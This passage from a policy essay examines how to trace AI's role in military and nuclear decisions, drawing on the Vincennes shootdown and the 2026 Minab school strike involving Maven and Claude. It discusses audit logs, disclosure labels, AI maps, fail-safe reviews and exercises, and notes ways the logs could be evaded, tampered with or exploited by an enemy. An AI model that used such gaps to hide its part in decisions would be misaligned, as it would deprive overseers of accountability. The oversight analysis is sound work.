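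A person with full control of the log could do all of that in seconds, so another office has to hold a copy of the latest digest, updated perhaps once a minute. A rewritten log would end in a different digest from that copy. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described linked digests in 1991 as a way to prove when a document existed, and their company later printed digests in the classified advertisements of the New York Times. Two military headquarters could hold each other's digests. Anyone could still change entries made after the latest exchange, up to about a minute's worth.

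An unbroken chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the other office received its copy, but not that they were true or complete when someone wrote them. If the analyst behind the false report on the Chinese ship had used a chatbot on an unlogged computer and typed the answer into a logged one, the log would have passed every test and listed a human as the author.

### The airliner that was climbing

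On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded throughout, and its tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off and sending a civilian transponder code. But men in the combat centre reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and then called out that it was descending towards them.

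Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty read the tapes afterwards and trusted them over the crew's recollections, partly because data from another American warship, USS Sides, matched the tapes. Kahn and colleagues say the system itself identified the plane as civilian, which goes a little beyond the recording. The recording contained altitudes and a transponder code that people still had to interpret.

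The tapes also recorded some of what the operators did at their consoles, and suggested that one man had left his transponder query aimed at the airport for about a minute and a half after the airliner took off. He could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, which would explain why he reported a military code. Without the record of his settings, investigators would have had only his own account of seeing that code.

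The tapes could not show why trained people read rising numbers as a descent. The investigators blamed stress and expectation. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later inquiries, including one by Newsweek, attributed the disaster to errors by overwhelmed personnel.

The correct altitudes were on the ship's screens at the time, although the case is often told as one in which the truth came out too late. The large displays in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing. To find out, someone had to read its altitude from a small screen, remember it, and compare it with the next reading, during a flight that lasted about seven minutes. An officer with no other job could have done this in seconds. A simple program could also have done it, but it could not have detected that the altitudes contradicted what the crew were saying aloud unless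 someone gave it that information.

### The school in Minab

The Navy published its findings on the Vincennes the month after the shootdown. The Pentagon had published no findings on the 28 February 2026 strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, nearly nine months later. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and other counts differ slightly.

Few of the facts are official, and the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The physical evidence also suggests that the strike was American. Just Security describes video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval compound next to the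 school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

American forces also used AI in the wider campaign. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Anthropic's model Claude worked with it. Claude's role is less clear, because accounts of it differ widely. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes what Claude did, if anything, with this building.

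Everything published about the cause comes from unnamed sources, including officials. In March they said a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, probably because it used outdated targeting data. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. In July three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

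All of that could have happened without any AI. The officials who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and so did the sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

Later reports described a larger role for AI. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause along with flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised this, but its headline is much stronger than the finding. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human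 made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the inquiry's evidence.

These accounts can all be true. The database may have listed the building as a military facility, Maven may have recommended it for that reason, and people may have approved it in a hurry. If so, AI was present at the recommendation stage, but its influence is uncertain, because planners working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Staff had probably reviewed many of them before the war, but without Maven they might have struck fewer sites that day and had longer to check each one. As for soundness, The New York Times reported that the pictures were seven years old. Pictures that old are poor evidence of a building's current use, whether a person or a program relies on them.

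The people who might know more have said little. Futurism reported that in March the Pentagon refused to say whether an AI system had suggested the attack, so the public could not learn even whether AI was involved. The Pentagon began a formal investigation that month and interviewed service members, but an accompanying review of the intelligence was delayed, according to a July CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

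Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault in the strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. If his account is right, even the head of the company that made the model could not establish whether it was involved. The Pentagon and its contractors presumably hold any usable record.

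A log like the one in the table would show whether Maven proposed the site or a planner added it, which picture the software used, whether anyone sent Claude a request about the building, and who opened the file and for how long. The log would not contain the analyst's 2019 note, but its list of inputs would show that the note was missing. No outsider seems to know whether such a log exists.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. But The Yeshiva World notes that Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the official databases. Although these changes should improve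 Maven's output, the published descriptions do not mention better records of who relied on it.

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One is that its AI should be traceable, meaning that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. A 2023 directive repeats the commitment, but only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

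It is less clear how much force the principles have in 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn them publicly, and CNN still treated traceability as a requirement in its September report on the Chinese ship. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy, announced in January, prioritizes adopting AI quickly.

Even in full force, the principle mainly covers how developers build and document a system. A contractor could meet it by documenting a model thoroughly, without recording who used the model on 28 February or what they asked it. No public rule seems to require a log entry each time AI contributes to an intelligence assessment. The classified rules for nuclear systems may be stricter, but much of the AI that could affect a nuclear decision would be outside those systems.

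A rule that requires logs to be kept would also need to require someone to read them. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, complains that after grave harm to civilians, nothing obliges the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit or account publicly for what happened. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk concerns "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

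### Using the log in the live minutes

Nobody is going to read a whole log during a 15-minute warning. Software could extract a one-line summary and show it beside the claim, such as "AI count, picture six hours old, no analyst has viewed it". An officer can read that in about five seconds. In Minab, the most useful line would have given the picture's age, with or without any mention of AI. If the software finds no record, the display should show that, because officers might take a blank space to mean no AI was involved.

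Software could also warn officers when a claim rests on AI alone. It would trace the claim back through the log and raise an alert if nobody had examined the original picture or intercept. Clicking "approve" would not count as examining it. Even this rule might have missed the error about the Chinese ship, because the analyst had the intelligence about the cargo manifest and gave it to the chatbot. A log can show that a person had the evidence on screen, but not that the person reached the conclusion from it.

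Such alerts would have to be rare. If ten of the 40 claims in a briefing triggered alerts, officers would soon learn to dismiss them. A command could limit the alerts to claims that someone cites as a reason for raising the alert level or choosing an option.

A third possibility is to assign a second officer to the log. In the earlier time budget for a 15-minute warning, one officer doing all the checks left the president three minutes. If a second officer looked up the program while the first made the other checks, the president would have five. In a slow crisis, the second officer could, for example, spend a whole shift tracing the dozen claims that mattered most.

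The second officer would also need the standing to interrupt. Aboard the Vincennes, someone called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, but the ship still fired.

### What a log would cost

The log would be easier to store than to read. If 5,000 staff each made 100 requests a day, and each entry took up 20 kilobytes, the log would grow by 10 gigabytes a day, which a phone could store. But reading that day's 500,000 entries at ten seconds each would take one person 58 days of nonstop work. Officers would therefore have to search the log. An ordinary database query is enough to find every claim that used a particular model. For vaguer questions, officers might want to search with an AI, and they would then be relying on a second program to find out what the first one did.

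Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a log of this kind would reveal which sources a command used and what its leaders were worried about, so many officers could not see all of it. The display could still show an officer without the right clearance that a cleared analyst had examined the original intercept, while keeping the intercept itself hidden. That officer would have to take the analyst's word for what it contained, much as officers do now.

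People may also write differently when they know investigators will read the log. Petrov got into trouble over an empty journal, and an officer who remembered that might enter a cautious estimate instead of an honest one. A command could promise not to punish anyone for an early estimate that turned out to be wrong, but after a catastrophe few people would trust the promise.

An officer could also easily mistake a mark showing that the log is intact for one showing that the assessment is correct. The display could distinguish the two by putting "record unaltered" next to "picture seven years old", though a tired officer may still notice only the first. A better design would probably omit "record unaltered" and warn the officer only when the record fails its check.

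The log would also be useful to an enemy, who could read it to learn which evidence alarms American officers and which they ignore. With a stolen account, the enemy could add false entries, and the chain of digests would preserve them along with the real ones. Even just breaking the chain during a crisis might make officers doubt a true warning.

Engineers can reduce the risk that an attack on the log disables the warning system by using a one-way link, which lets warning computers send copies to the log but lets nothing travel back. This suits investigators, who can read the log later. But showing officers a log entry beside each claim on their warning display requires data to travel back, which gives an attacker a path into the warning computers. Putting the entries on a separate screen would protect those computers, but an attacker could still mislead the officers who read it. A command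 that doubts it can protect that screen might reasonably keep the full log for investigators and show crews only the age and source of each input, which the warning system can display without using the log.

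## What labels, reviews and exercises could add

Staff can learn a good deal about AI's role months before a crisis. They can list where AI feeds into nuclear decisions, test the programs, rehearse their failures and require analysts to declare the AI they used. This preparation takes little or no time during the crisis, but it helps staff more in finding where AI is present than in judging how much it influenced a particular decision.

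### Declaring the use of AI

Shanahan proposes the simplest rule, which is that national security leaders should require, at a minimum, "explicit disclosure of any use of GenAI" in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. (GenAI is generative AI, which writes text or makes images.) An analyst would take seconds to add a line to the report, and anyone who read it would know that AI had been used.

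The rule would not cover the vision model that counted 14 launchers, because a model that finds objects in pictures does not generate anything. Analysts also can't always tell whether an assessment will end up supporting a nuclear option. A report on fuel deliveries to an air base, written for conventional planners in the first week of a crisis, might enter a nuclear estimate in the second week. Shanahan describes this route himself. The rule would have to cover nearly every report about a nuclear-armed adversary to close this second gap.

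The label would then be very common, and officers would learn little from it. Information theory gives the average amount a reader learns from a yes-or-no label, in bits:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If half of all reports carry the label, it provides 1 bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss. If 95 per cent carry it, it provides 0.29 bits, and at 99 per cent, 0.08 bits. These figures assume every label is correct and none is lost on the way.

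A signal can carry few bits on average and still be useful. A missile alarm is silent almost all the time, so it averages fewer bits than any of these labels, but it is useful because the crew acts on the rare occasions when it sounds. If 95 of 100 reports carry an AI label, the label is the common signal, and an officer who wanted to examine labelled reports more closely would have 95 to examine. The five unlabelled reports would stand out, but some of them may have lost their labels.

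A narrower label would mark only claims that rest on AI alone, meaning no person has examined the underlying picture or intercept and no other source supports the claim. The table assumes that one report in ten contains such a claim.

| Label | Share of reports that carry it | Average information | Reports to check, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI, while half of reports involve it | 50% | 1 bit | 50 |
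| Any use of AI, once it is routine | 95% | 0.29 bits | 95 |
| Any use of AI, once it is nearly universal | 99% | 0.08 bits | 99 |
| A claim rests on AI alone | 10% | 0.47 bits | 10 |

The narrower label also shows where the AI was used, since it is attached to a claim rather than to a whole report. It takes more work, because somebody has to establish whether a person examined the evidence. At a minute per claim, labeling a briefing with 40 claims would take 40 minutes. There would easily be time for that in a two-week crisis, but during a missile warning software would have to apply the labels from a log. Analysts could also avoid the label by opening a picture for just a second.

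A label might lead an officer to discard a true warning. Suppose 100 claims carry the label and 90 of them are true. An officer who distrusts AI and ignores a fifth of them at random would discard 18 true claims and only two false ones. If the label instead prompts a check that catches eight of the ten false claims and wrongly rejects two of the 90 true ones, it does much more good than harm, but only because of the check.

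People might not discount claims labelled as coming from an AI. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants changed their answers more often when they believed the advice came from an AI. The same label could make one officer too sceptical and another too trusting, so it should come with an instruction about what to check.

Officers may have no time to check a result labeled "AI" in the last minutes before a decision. Agahi expects AI to help confirm real launches, and an officer who discounted a good match because of that label would be ignoring evidence. Missile warnings would be better if they showed the direct sensor reading next to the AI's result, without a label that says only "AI".

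### Mapping where AI touches nuclear decisions

Shanahan also wants a map of how AI could influence nuclear decisions, including through conventional and intelligence systems. Staff would rank the influences from most likely to most dangerous and give the results to senior civilian and military leaders. General Cotton had asked for something similar in 2024, when he commanded STRATCOM. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, he told a conference that research must map the cascading risks and unintended pathways that AI could bring into nuclear decisions.

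With a good map, an officer looking at an estimate of enemy readiness could find out within a minute or two that it normally draws on a vision model's count of launchers. The officer would then know whether and where AI is involved on a typical day, but not whether the model produced today's count or whether the count changed anyone's mind.

The obvious difficulty is the network's size. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and the Federation of American Scientists memo puts the whole network at over 200 components, though Cortino and Murphy's count is higher. With 200 components, there are 19,900 pairs to check. If an engineer needs half an hour to check whether either component in a pair passes AI output to the other, the job would take that engineer about five working years. Adding 1,000 conventional and intelligence systems would raise the total to about 180 working years.

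Staff could avoid most of this work by tracing backwards from what reaches the president. If ten regular assessments reach the president in a crisis, each with eight main inputs, and each of those has eight inputs of its own, there would be 720 links to check. One person could check them in nine weeks at half an hour each. This shortcut would miss anything further back, such as the data a contractor used to train a model.

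A map also goes out of date. If 2 per cent of the links change each month and nobody updates it, more than a fifth will be wrong after a year. Shanahan therefore expects the studies to need continual refinement. Informal use is harder to capture because a map lists only the tools that a command knows about, and the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship may not have been one of them. An anonymous survey of analysts might reveal more than an official inventory. An enemy who stole the map would also learn which model to deceive.

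Even so, the map seems the most worthwhile of these measures, because labels, tests and exercises work better when staff know which programs matter.

### Fail-safe reviews and a risk framework

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear state to review its systems with AI in mind. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, published the paper in September 2026. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

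Williams argues that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews. Reviewers may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She also says too few people understand both fields, because the builders of frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

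A review would add to the map and provide some evidence on soundness. It takes no time during a crisis, and a state can carry one out alone, without trusting any other government. But it describes the systems as they were when the reviewers saw them. If a review takes a year and a contractor updates a model every three months, the findings may describe a version four updates old. Reviewers could address this by examining how a command handles updates, including who approves a new version, whether crews can go back to the old one, and whether the command can still work with the AI switched off.

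The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a standard method for judging each program before the military adopts it. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, would write it. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would apply it. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the digital office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the defence and energy departments oversee the arsenal, so that officials discuss AI risks when they decide how to modernise it.

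The framework would include three kinds of test:

- Engineers would measure how often a model makes things up, using data like the data it would meet in service.
- Operators would use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, to show how readily they defer to it.
- Specialists would attack the system to see how both the software and its operators respond.

The first and third kinds bear on soundness, and the second on influence. The first could be slow, because under the rule of thumb used for false alarms, engineers would need about 3,000 answers without a fabrication to be reasonably sure that the fabrication rate was below one in 1,000. If a person needs five minutes to check each answer against secret sources, the checks would take 250 hours, and they might all have to be repeated for a new version of the model.

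A more serious objection is that STRATCOM would help to write the tests, apply them and use the programs that passed, which is a good reason to have an independent review as well. Another is that the framework covers only the care of warheads and NC3, so much of the AI that could affect a president's view of an adversary would never face these tests. The ship report, for example, came from a chatbot at Special Operations Command.

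### Exercises in which the AI fails

Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no current model or simulation can capture all of nuclear command in a real crisis. These exercises are still the best way to learn about AI's influence before a crisis.

A military command could make the AI fail during an exercise without telling the crew. Umpires might add eight false launchers to the vision model's count, then record whether the crew noticed and how long it took. If some crews received the false count, some the correct one and some no AI count, the differences between their estimates would show how much the AI tends to shift such crews' estimates. Exercises might also protect people directly, since participants in Burga's experiment who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to launch on its bad warning. But that failure had happened minutes earlier,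 and nobody seems to know whether the effect would last a year.

The results would give only a rough estimate of how often crews miss false launchers. If ten crews out of 20 missed them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. Exercises could also teach crews to doubt the AI far too much, for example if it failed in one exercise out of four but in only one real warning out of 1,000. Most exercises should therefore include an AI that works, and umpires should count rejecting a true warning as a mistake too.

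Surprise exercises can be dangerous because crews may mistake test data for a real warning. Test data went out as real in November 1979 and again in March 1980, and crews recognised it at once only the second time, when NORAD had warned them in advance. A command can safely surprise one crew only if the exercise runs on separate equipment and the other command posts know about it.

### Giving the president more time

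In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, urges nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. His main aim is to reduce the danger of nuclear war in general, but the change would also help officers find out what AI had done.

In the earlier time budget, one officer needed 27 minutes to do every check except finding the fault. A 15-minute warning left ten minutes, and a 30-minute warning left 25. Five more minutes would let the officer rerun the program without one of its inputs. If the president were willing to wait an hour, the officer could finish all the checks, and planners could draw up a second list of options without AI. The extra time would also help against errors in older software and against AI that nobody had put on the map.

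A president who waits may lose forces, advisers and communication links. An adversary who expects the president to wait may be more tempted to strike the command system first. A state with missile submarines hidden at sea risks less by waiting than one whose missiles are all in known silos. AI could reduce that advantage. Shanahan warns that AI-enhanced surveillance able to find submarines would undermine confidence in retaliation.

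A smaller step would be a standing rule to wait until a sensor channel that does not use machine learning has confirmed the attack. The president could still override the rule, but would have to do so knowingly.

### What American law requires

Congress has mainly addressed who acts when AI is used in nuclear systems. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear order, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That requirement applies only after the president has decided, so a president could act on a briefing written entirely by AI without violating it, as long as people carried out the order.

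The executive branch has pledged slightly more. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated to the other members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty the earlier pledge to keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing the president's decisions. That pledge covers the briefing too, but it still requires only that a person be present.

The 2026 act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many speed up the military's adoption of AI, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards and policies for governing it. The act also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 likewise orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced systems faster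 while keeping them reliable, controllable and accountable, and that it gave officials 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons.

Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, describe the versions of the 2027 defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual bill in June to ensure that humans retain authority over the use of lethal force. The provision again concerns who authorises force, and a person can have full authority without knowing where the information came from.

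Congress could put a disclosure rule or an annual map of AI in nuclear decision-making into the same bill. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this bill is one of the few Congress has to pass every year. The map would work well as a yearly report to the armed services committees, because somebody would have to update it.

### Agreements between states

Kimball also wants nuclear states to tell a standing group of government experts regularly which AI tools they use in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks. In a September editorial for the Arms Control Association, he also proposed independent audits. Officials can report only what they know, so a duty to report would push each government to find out first what AI it uses.

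He also proposes "firebreaks", barriers that stop software from moving towards nuclear use without human approval. For example, AI that assists early warning would have no physical connection to launch systems. He would also keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets, including the adaptive planning that STRATCOM does during a crisis. If a state kept to that ban, a president would know that AI had not chosen the targets in the options, although it could still have shaped the intelligence behind them. The ban would slow planning and perhaps reduce the number of options.

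Limits like these are hard to verify, and Lin includes the difficulty of verifying international agreements among his five principles for using AI responsibly in nuclear forces. Kimball thinks states could check a freeze on missile launchers remotely, using their own intelligence, but they can't check software that way. An inspector who examined a warning program would have no way to know whether the computer was still running it the next day. Inspections could also show an adversary how to fool a government's sensors, which no government wants.

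How much a promise about AI needs verification depends on what a state would gain by breaking it. An unverified ban on using AI to plan strikes faster would be fragile, because a state that secretly broke it might gain an advantage. But a state that broke a promise to map its own AI would gain little and would run a higher risk of starting a war by mistake. Such a promise can be worth making without inspectors, though a rival would still have to take the reports on trust.

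Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), which launches a project at the University of Pennsylvania, is fairly optimistic about such agreements. It suggests that states might find more room to cooperate on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on the rest of either field. In response to the worry that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, it argues that armed forces take years to absorb new technology. It also argues that testing standards for commercial AI are partly public, so an agreement could cite them more easily than secret military standards. The argument about slow adoption is stronger for a warning system that needs certification than for a chatbot, which an analyst can start using in an afternoon.

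The project pays particular attention to what Beijing might accept. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that AI was among the subjects of Xi Jinping's White House visit in September 2026. Two months later, the Arms Control Association article *AI and Nuclear Command* was still calling for cooperative agreements to put human control into practice.

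Russia may be harder to bring into an agreement. In December 2024 it objected to the use of "traceability" and "explainability" in international agreements on military AI, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The terms are vague, though the objection also suits a government that dislikes such limits. States could replace "traceability" with something they can measure, such as whether a duty officer can name, within two minutes, the program and the sensor behind a claim. Each state could test that in its own exercises without showing anyone else its software.
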